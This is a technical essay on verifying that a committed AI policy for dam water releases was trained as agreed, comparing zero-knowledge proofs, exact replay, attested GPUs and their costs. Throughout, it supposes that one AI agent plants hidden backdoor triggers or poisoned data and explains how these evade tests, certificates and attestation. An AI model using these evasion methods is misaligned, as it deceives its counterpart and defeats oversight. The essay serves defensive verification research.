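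3. B picks a random *t*, say 7, and computes *g*(7) = 272.
4. B obtains *w*(7) = 17 and *x*(7) = 16, and checks that 17·16 = 272.

To claim 27, A would have to send a different polynomial, such as 6 + 11*t* + 4*t*². This passes the second step, since its values at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 are 6 and 21, which add up to 27, but it gives 279 at *t* = 7. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and B picks from about 2^255 values, so A has practically no chance of going undetected. For a list of a million numbers, the protocol takes 20 rounds, each of which halves the number of terms left in the sum.

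In the last step, B needs *w*(7) but doesn't know *w*. With a polynomial commitment, A commits to all its weights beforehand and can later prove the value of *w* at one point without revealing anything else about the weights. The commitment also stops A from using different weights in different equations.

A can compute the random points by hashing everything it has sent so far, so B doesn't have to be online to pick them. The hashing leaves A almost no control over the points. Anyone can then check the finished proof, including the owner of a third dam, who would not be convinced by a transcript of a multiparty computation.

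### Joining the steps

The proof for one step shows that the new weights follow from the old ones. For the proofs to cover a whole run, each step must start from the same committed weights that the previous step ended with. The initial weights must match those the seed produces, and the final weights must match P.

Sending a separate proof for every training step would take up a lot of space. Kaizen, the system presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), avoids this by nesting the proofs. Each new proof shows that the latest step is correct and that the previous proof would have passed B's check. B only has to check the last proof, whose length doesn't depend on the number of steps.

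In zkDL, the trainer instead stacks the same operation from many layers and steps into one large table and proves them together. The proof doesn't need to follow the order of training, because A has already committed to the values that connect the layers. Stacking *N* copies of an operation adds only about log *N* to the length of its proof.

Both methods save work for B, but A still has to process every step. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that all existing proofs of the whole training process have this limitation, and look for a different approach.

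### Soundness and secrecy

A proof system is sound if A has only a negligible chance of convincing B of a false claim. Most of the systems here guarantee this only against a trainer with realistic computing power. Liang and colleagues put the chance of a successful forgery in their system at roughly one in 2^127. The proof covers every step, so B doesn't have to hope that it picked the right segments to check, as it would if it replayed 10 out of 1,000.

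A proof has zero knowledge if B learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. The formal definition requires a simulator, a program that has no access to A's secrets but produces proofs that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. B could have run the simulator itself, so A's proof gives B no further information. The simulator succeeds because it may choose the random points first and then write answers that fit them. A has to commit to its answers before it knows the points, so it can't forge a proof in the same way.

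B needs all of A's water orders for exact replay, but only the commitment to them for a zero-knowledge proof. A could even keep the weights secret, run P itself and prove that each decision came from the committed network. In the river case, however, B receives P, which might reveal some of the water orders even though the proof doesn't, because trained networks can memorize some of their examples.

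The usual commitment schemes also rely on random public numbers, and they are secure only if nobody knows certain mathematical relationships among those numbers. If A chose them, it might be able to open its commitment to different weights and prove a false claim. A and B should therefore derive these numbers from a joint coin toss or a public beacon too.

### How long proving takes

The first practical systems handled very simple models. One from 2023 was for logistic regression, a method with a single layer of weights. Srivastava and colleagues report that it took 72 seconds and produced a 350 MB proof for one pass through 262,144 examples. When Liang and colleagues ran its code on their own hardware, a proof took 10 minutes, plus about an hour for the commitments.

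Sun and colleagues extended proofs of training to deep networks with zkDL. On a graphics processor, it generates proofs in less than a second per training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 images. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023) announced an earlier version, which was claimed to need less than a minute and 20 kB per step for a network with 200 million parameters.

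Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16. The proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check. Some later papers quote 22 minutes, a figure from the February 2024 version of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, which also reported a smaller proof (1.36 MB) and a faster check (103 milliseconds).

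At 15 minutes per step, one pass through 50,000 pictures would take almost 33 days. Srivastava and colleagues estimated that their replay method was about 220 times more efficient on the same task. They add that Kaizen used a simplified VGG-11, smaller than the original. The gap between Kaizen and zkDL is even larger, but their networks differ, and Kaizen also takes time to compress the whole run into one short proof.

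### Proofs of fine-tuning

Most later proofs cover fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small adapter. This leaves far fewer weights to update, but every example must still pass through the whole model.

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a cryptographic proof that covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the adapter's updates for Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their 2025 preprint, *zkLoRA*, describes this as the first such proof for fine-tuning large language models. The proof uses sumcheck for the matrix products and lookup tables for functions such as softmax.

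Akgül and colleagues report that a training step on texts of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds to prove with a small adapter and 31.2 seconds with one twice the size. Keeping the choice of examples secret added about 6%. Combining 10,000 step proofs took another 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors. The final proof was 4.1 MB long, and a laptop checked it in 181 milliseconds. The fixed-point arithmetic made the model predict text slightly worse.

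These figures need independent confirmation because the preprint describes one pass through the data as 10,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 640,000 examples, but its largest data set has 200,000.

The rule for accepting an update is a more serious problem. To allow for approximation errors, Akgül and colleagues let each new weight differ from the exact result by a small tolerance, which is at least 0.003 at their default setting. If A pushed a weight the same way in each of 3,125 steps, it could move that weight by more than 9, far more than a typical adapter weight. Proof-of-learning has the same weakness. B should require equations that permit only one result for each step.

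*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes proofs of a more modest claim, that the new weights differ from a trusted model's only in a limited way, such as by a small total amount or in only a few weights. Shang and Chen give hidden backdoors as one reason for wanting such limits. The proof would rule out a complete replacement of the model, but, as Choi and colleagues warned, A may need only a very small change to insert a backdoor.

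### Certifying only the finished model

Liang and colleagues leave out the training altogether. In zkLLMPoT, an auditor certifies how well the finished model performs on texts of its choice:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's average error in predicting the next word, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights give the score it reports.

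The trainer can't tailor the model to the test, because it commits to the weights before it sees the texts.

On one graphics processor, a proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The trainer also needs 2 to 3.5 minutes to commit to each of the smaller models, but only has to do this once. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on made-up numbers and added up the results, so a complete proof might take longer. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) produced complete proofs for a single pass through reward models, which score the answers of other models. These proofs took 50 to 206 seconds for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

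| Source | What the trainer proves | Model and input | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | A training step and all earlier ones | 10 million parameters, 16 pictures | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | Fine-tuning of an adapter | 64 texts of up to 2,048 tokens | 16.8 seconds per step | 4.1 MB for the run | 0.18 seconds |
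| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, one text of 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds | 17 to 20 MB | Under 0.5 seconds |

The table gives another reason to be cautious about the fine-tuning figures. A step with 64 full-length texts contains 256 times as many tokens as the test by Liang and colleagues, and it includes a backward pass. Yet Akgül and colleagues report proving it in less than half the time. A very small base model might explain part of the difference.

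zkLLMPoT is cheap because it proves so little of the computation. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter means processing about 51 million texts of 512 tokens. Each needs a forward and a backward pass, which together take about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone. A proof of the whole training would therefore cover about 150 million times as much computation as a proof of one forward pass.

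The saving removes the protection that B needs. Suppose A's trigger is a certain reading that ends in 7313, and B tests P on 1,000 ordinary reports. The chance that any of them contains the trigger is only about 10%. Even if one does, and the trigger raises P's error on that report by 5 points, the average error rises by only 0.005. By contrast, Liang and colleagues expect the fine-tuning effects they want to certify to change the average by about 0.3.

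If the trigger is a digital signature, B's test has practically no chance of including a valid one. No efficient black-box test can detect the signature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, and B learns even less than a black-box tester would, because it sees only the overall score. The proof fixes the architecture, so A couldn't add layers for the signature checker, but A could still try to write the checker into the existing weights, as Draguns and colleagues did with a cryptographic trigger in a language model.

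B could use the method to test for a specific trigger it suspects. Once A has committed to P, B could ask for P's score on 500 reports that all end in 7313. This works only if B guesses the trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a general guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

### Proofs about average error

An older line of theory has the same limitation. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification, named after the standard theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. An untrusted prover helps a verifier to find a model *h*. Whatever the prover does, the verifier must, with high probability, either reject or end up with a model for which

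error(*h*) ≤ (lowest error of any model in an agreed class) + ε.

The error is the probability that *h* gives the wrong answer on an example drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The verifier's check doesn't depend on how the prover trained the model. For some problems, the verifier needs much less data to check the result than it would need to learn the model itself.

Suppose ε is 1%. If one report in 10,000 contains A's trigger by chance, the escape clause adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the error, well within the limit. If the trigger were a signature, the clause would add practically nothing. B can't solve this by choosing a smaller ε, because A writes its own reports and can deliberately insert the trigger on any dry day.

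### What a full proof leaves open

As with secure multiparty computation, B can't screen secret data for poison. A could instead prove some facts about its documents. Akgül and colleagues, for example, prove that training never exceeds a quota for each category of text. But the smallest quota in their experiments was 300 items per pass, which is more than the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed. The categories also come from labels attached to the data, so B would have to trust whoever wrote the labels.

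B still has to understand the recipe and help generate the seed, because a proof would be just as valid if either were rigged. The proof also doesn't show whether A fixed the data and the recipe before learning the seed, so B needs commitments to both that are dated before the seed was generated. The owner of the third dam needs these commitments too, along with evidence that A and B didn't collude to choose the seed. A beacon number from a minute they had announced in advance would be better evidence than their own record of a coin toss.

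## Cost and feasibility at frontier scale

A month of computing may be acceptable for proving that A trained a small river policy as agreed. If A and B instead committed themselves through a general-purpose agent, they would have to safeguard one of the largest training runs in the world. Researchers have tested the safeguards only on much smaller runs, so any cost estimate for a run that large is an extrapolation.

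### A reference run

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of fractional numbers. In September 2025, the largest published estimate was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for the language model Grok 4. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, and appears in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). An Epoch AI overview page that links to data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run.

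Larger training runs may well have taken place since Grok 4, but developers often keep their compute figures secret. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the totals below would be too low by a factor of five.

Epoch AI also estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 GPUs. If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum, this site could finish the reference run in 21 days. The run takes about 350 million GPU-hours, which would cost $700 million at $2 per hour.

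### Scaling up the safeguards

Arun and colleagues report that their reproducible operators, RepOps, add around 60% to the running time on one A100 GPU, so two runs with RepOps take about 3.2 times as long as one ordinary run. They also estimate that producing a cryptographic proof of a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much compute as the computation itself.

The totals and times in the table are calculated on the assumption that a safeguard slows a large run by the same factor as a small one. Slower work is counted as extra computation. The rows for exact replay include both parties' runs, done one after the other.

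| Safeguard | Basis of the estimate | Cost relative to an ordinary run | Total for the reference run (FLOP) | Time at a site like New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 21 days |
| Attested hardware | Eight GPUs in one machine | 1.1 to 1.24 | 5.5 to 6.2 × 10^26 | 23 to 26 days |
| Exact replay on identical equipment | Overhead listed for NVIDIA's Megatron Core | 2.04 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 42 days |
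| Exact replay with RepOps, 2025 | One GPU | 3.2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 66 days |
| Exact replay with RepOps, 2026 | 48 GPUs | 10.4 | 5.2 × 10^27 | 7 months |
| Proof of training | General estimate for current proof systems | At least 10,000 | At least 5 × 10^30 | At least 570 years |

A second run is expensive but possible. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. If a GPT-4-scale run takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that is nine reference runs a month. B's difficulty would be getting access to such a site. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so B would probably have to rent from one of them and make sure that the company had no ties to A.

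The table omits secure multiparty computation because its feasibility depends more on communication than on computation. In the adapter sessions of Xie and colleagues, each party exchanged about 26 GB for every batch of 32 film reviews. At a generous 100 tokens per review, that is about 8 MB per token. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a trillion-parameter model could process about 83 trillion tokens in the reference run. At 8 MB per token, each party would exchange 670 million terabytes, which would take 170 years over a terabit-per-second line.

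Even that is far too low, because Xie and colleagues ran only eight fairly narrow layers on shares. A trillion-parameter model with 100 layers would have about 350 times as many internal values per token. If communication grew in proportion, the exchange would take about 60,000 years, and active security would add to that.

Checkpoints need a lot of storage. With Adam, a common optimizer, a checkpoint contains each weight and two running averages for it. In 32-bit format, a trillion-parameter checkpoint takes 12 TB, and 100 checkpoints take 1,200 TB. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fuller record, with the weights, gradients, optimizer state, seeds and data for every step, and expect it to cause major storage bottlenecks. Over 100,000 steps, the checkpoints alone would take 1.2 million TB. Hashing is less of a problem. At the speed Arun and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter model,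 hashing a trillion-parameter checkpoint would take about half an hour, and several processors could share the work.

The coin toss and the commitments take almost no computation at any scale. Screening the data with a billion-parameter filter adds little more, about 0.03% of the computation in the reference run for 83 trillion tokens. But Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker could get past even a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison by poisoning less than 0.0003% of a 100-trillion-token corpus.

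### What the small tests leave out

The 2025 RepOps measurements come from single GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues also tested rounding logs from single GPUs, on models with up to 117 million parameters. OPEN-1B, the run by Donaghy and colleagues on 48 GPUs, took about 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The reference run takes about 130,000 times as much compute as OPEN-1B.

A run of that size uses many thousands of GPUs, and some will fail during it. If the software continues with fewer GPUs, the rounding changes unless the software combines results in a fixed order, as OPEN-1B did. A and B could instead keep identical spare machines ready, swap one in whenever a machine fails, and repeat the interrupted step.

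Low-precision arithmetic limits the choice of method. Keeping rounding logs would cancel the time developers save by using 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Exact sums suit 4-bit numbers, but Rhyner and colleagues tested them on at most four GPUs.

In large-scale reinforcement learning, developers often have some machines generate answers while others update the weights, to avoid idle time. With this asynchronous training, a slow machine may return an answer generated with weights from several steps earlier. To repeat the run, B therefore has to know which weights produced each answer and in what order the answers arrived.

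A could record both, but B couldn't tell whether A's record of the arrival order was accurate. If ten answers arrived close together, A could choose any of 10! (about 3.6 million) orders. The recipe could fix the order in advance and make every update wait for the right answers, but then some machines would sit idle.

### Attested hardware

Attestation avoids these problems because the chips sign a statement about which program they ran, so nobody has to repeat the run. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current system that uses Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The processor runs the program in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of memory that the processor encrypts with keys the machine's operator never has. The GPUs extend this protection to the weights and data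 they work on.

A and B could use such a system as follows:

1. They agree on a disk image with the operating system, the libraries, the training program and the hashes of the recipe and data. They then calculate its measurement, a hash of the software that the machine loads when it starts.
2. A starts the image on its machines, and each processor measures what it loads.
3. B sends a fresh random number, so that A can't reuse an old statement. The processor signs a statement containing this number and the measurement, and each GPU signs a report about its own state.
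4. B checks that the signing keys have valid certificates from the chip makers and that the measurement matches the agreed image.
5. The program checks the data against the agreed hashes and trains P using the joint seed. It then hashes the final weights and has the processor sign that hash too.

B doesn't need a GPU or a copy of A's data for this. Rounding differences don't matter, because nobody compares two runs. As with a proof of training, B still has to worry about poisoned data and a rigged recipe.

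Asad and Grunseid trained models with about 41 to 43 billion parameters on eight B200 GPUs, with and without this protection. With 16-bit numbers, the protection lengthened a training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds (13%) for one model and by 11% for another. With 8-bit numbers, the increase was 24%. The extra time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, while the calculations ran at normal speed.

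These results come from employees of Confidential.ai, and all eight GPUs were in one machine. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly, but protected mode blocks this, so data sent between machines must pass through the main processors at both ends. The encrypted link between a processor and a GPU carries only about 10 GB per second.

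Suppose 64 GPUs share a trillion-parameter model and many such groups train together. After each step, every GPU has 31 GB of gradients in 16-bit format to combine with those of the other groups. The usual method sends about twice that much data, which would take 6 seconds at 10 GB per second. If a step normally takes 30 seconds, this would lengthen it by about 20%, or less if the software can calculate while it sends.

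The overhead can be far higher. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that protected training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, because the software had to encrypt and authenticate many small messages separately. Grouping the gradients into larger messages reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about threefold. They also explain that the number of protected exchanges grows with the number of GPUs. The 10% to 13% from a single machine is therefore an optimistic estimate for a run on thousands of GPUs.

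### Whom B has to trust

Instead of trusting A, B has to trust Intel and NVIDIA to design their chips properly and keep their signing keys safe. B also has to trust whoever can physically reach the machines, which is A if A trains P in its own data centre.

Older equipment offers less protection. For example, the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between GPUs, while its successor, the B100, encrypts both (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) point to a history of side-channel flaws in Intel's enclaves, which let outsiders infer secrets from signs such as timing. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also published physical attacks that defeated the protections of enclaves in current use.

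Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. A could buy a GPU, take it apart in a laboratory and use its key to sign a report about a run that never took place in an enclave. B could require a list of the chips for the run and reject reports from any others, but A could then attack a chip on the list.

A large run also gives A many targets. With eight GPUs per machine, 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 machines, and a single machine under A's control could send false gradients to the rest. A can't read or change encrypted messages on the network, but it can delay them, which could affect the order of the answers in asynchronous reinforcement learning.

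### Snapshots and shared data centres

Shavit proposes a less demanding use of trusted chips. Each chip's built-in software periodically saves a copy of the part of the network in that chip's memory. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips and compare the copies with the trainer's transcript, so they don't have to rely only on evidence the trainer wrote.

This would make it harder for A to train a different model and present B with a false history. But the snapshots are occasional, so A could make a small change between two of them. A could also edit the finished weights on an ordinary computer, so B would still have to compare P with the last checkpoint in the log.

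Shavit's 2023 proposal is a high-level design with open problems, and he notes that many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The proposal also doesn't cover small-scale training or fine-tuning, which anyone can do on a few consumer GPUs and which might be enough to insert a hidden trigger.

A and B could protect the machines by putting them in a data centre that they guard together, where nobody could enter a machine room alone. The machines would have no outside connection except a monitored one for publishing hashes. B's inspectors could read A's water records inside the building without taking copies away. Shavit cites the START arms-control treaties as a precedent, under which Russia allowed random US inspections of its missiles.

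Guards would cost little compared with the site. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion. Checking equipment that arrives from outside would be harder. The parties could buy more servers than they need, pick some at random and take them apart. But if A had tampered with one of 12,500 servers and B dismantled 1% of them, B would have only a 1% chance of finding it. A and B are AI agents, so they would also have to hire people as guards and trust them not to take bribes.

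A shared site would make attestation more useful, since an attacker would have to get past the guards to reach a chip. It would also help with exact replay, because the machines could repeat randomly chosen training segments while B's staff watched, without A's data leaving the building.

### What developers can certify today

Most developers have neither exact replay nor attested training. They can show that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, which is a much weaker claim. Integrity is harder to check during training than afterwards, as Banerjee and Aarne explain. A finished model has a fixed hash, and an operator can regularly compare the running copy with it. During training the weights change at every step, so there is no stable hash. Banerjee and Aarne see repeatable training runs as one promising solution.

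Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) say in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that nobody can reproduce a trained model bit for bit, so an outsider can't tell from its hash whether it came from the documented procedure. OPEN-1B is an exception.

Cesarano and Monperrus also found that a typical collection of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems depended on 11,508 further packages and contained about 392 million lines of code. At 100 lines a minute, one person would need about 33 working years to read it all. P's training would use only part of this software, but B would still be relying on a lot of code it hadn't read. The measurement in an attestation shows only that the code is the agreed version, so it wouldn't reveal a trigger mechanism already hidden in one of those packages.

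Several groups have built systems that produce signed records of training. In AIBoMGen, by Vandendriessche and colleagues, a neutral platform does the training. The platform hashes the data, the starting model, the settings, the software environment and the finished model, then signs the complete list. Users can upload data and choose settings but can't run their own code. This keeps them from interfering but limits the prototype to simple classification and regression tasks.

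If the platform is honest, the signature shows that it trained the model from those inputs. A and B would therefore need an operator they both trust, and such an operator could simply train P for them. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that enclaves could later reduce the need for this trust. They mention Atlas and Laminator, which already use enclaves, and AICert, which uses a security chip to record which software a machine started.

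In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a system that screens models entering a company. It checks signed claims about the data, code, settings and software behind each model, then admits the model, rejects it or sets it aside for review. They acknowledge that integrity checks alone can't rule out backdoors.

### From the checked weights to the policy at the dam

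Even if B is satisfied with the training, it still has to know that the P at A's dam is the one it checked. The parties publish hashes of the final weights and everything else that affects P's decisions, including the code that runs the network, the format of the reports and any standing instructions. Banerjee and Aarne warn that someone could swap those instructions for a version that contains a trigger.

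Operators often convert a model's weights to lower precision so that it runs faster. This changes the hash even when the conversion is harmless. The recipe should therefore include the conversion as its last step, and both parties should perform it and compare the results.

A's machine can then use attested inference, in which an enclave loads P, checks its hash and signs every decision along with the report it was based on. B accepts an order to release water only if the signature is valid. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1% to 3% for large language models on well-configured B200 GPUs, and 30% to 40% with standard software. For the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable loss of throughput, and the larger of the two models tested reached its limit at a lower load than it did without protection. This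 overhead would not matter for the river policy, which makes one decision a day.

In the river case, B has an even simpler option. Both parties receive both reports, so B can run its own copy of P every day and compare the orders. If A's machine gives a different order, somebody has changed something. P must give the same answer on both machines for this to work, but because it runs only once a day, it can use slow, reproducible arithmetic. B would need attested inference only if A's reports had to stay secret.

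These checks no longer apply once somebody trains P further, because the hash changes and the evidence covers only the old weights. A few hundred poisoned examples in an update for new gauges could add the hidden trigger that A failed to get into the original run. A and B can either freeze P for the length of the agreement or treat each update as a new training run with its own data commitment, coin toss and check. An update is usually short, so checking it takes less compute than checking the original run.

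P's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights. If P keeps notes from earlier days or looks up documents, A may be able to influence what P reads. The parties have to agree on these sources too, and record every change to them.

### Checking less than the whole run

If A and B decide that a full check of a frontier run costs too much, they could start from a public model and check only the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning takes 1% of the computation in the reference run, exact replay by both parties with RepOps would take about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A site like New Carlisle could do this in 16 hours for about $22 million. A cryptographic proof would still take over five years.

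This leaves the public model unchecked, and clean fine-tuning may not remove an escape clause the model already contains. If the model's maker hid one, A might know about it or buy the key. B can reduce this risk by choosing the public model, but then A has the same worry about B.

The parties could also postpone most of the checking. A publishes the hashes and stores the checkpoints and data, and B repeats parts of the run only if P does something suspicious. This costs little at first, and computing may be cheaper by the time B needs it. However, P will already be running the dams by then, and B might never ask for the check because a successful trigger may look like an ordinary decision. A must also face a penalty for losing the records.

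A small committed policy would be easier to check in full. Training OPEN-1B took four weeks and about 32,000 GPU-hours. Two such runs would cost about $130,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, so each party could train a 1.6-billion-parameter P on its own machines, and the two could compare the results bit for bit. For a network of 10 million parameters, even a proof of training may be practical.

But a small policy may depend on larger models that nobody has checked. Suppose the daily reports include long notes from the dam operators, and P is too small to process them. The parties might use a large language model to turn each note into ten numbers for P. If A has hidden a trigger in that model, a certain phrase could produce the numbers for an emergency, and P would correctly apply the emergency rule and let A keep its water. B could prevent this by limiting P's inputs to gauges that both sides can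 inspect, but P would then miss a real warning about a cracked spillway if it appeared only in the operators' notes.
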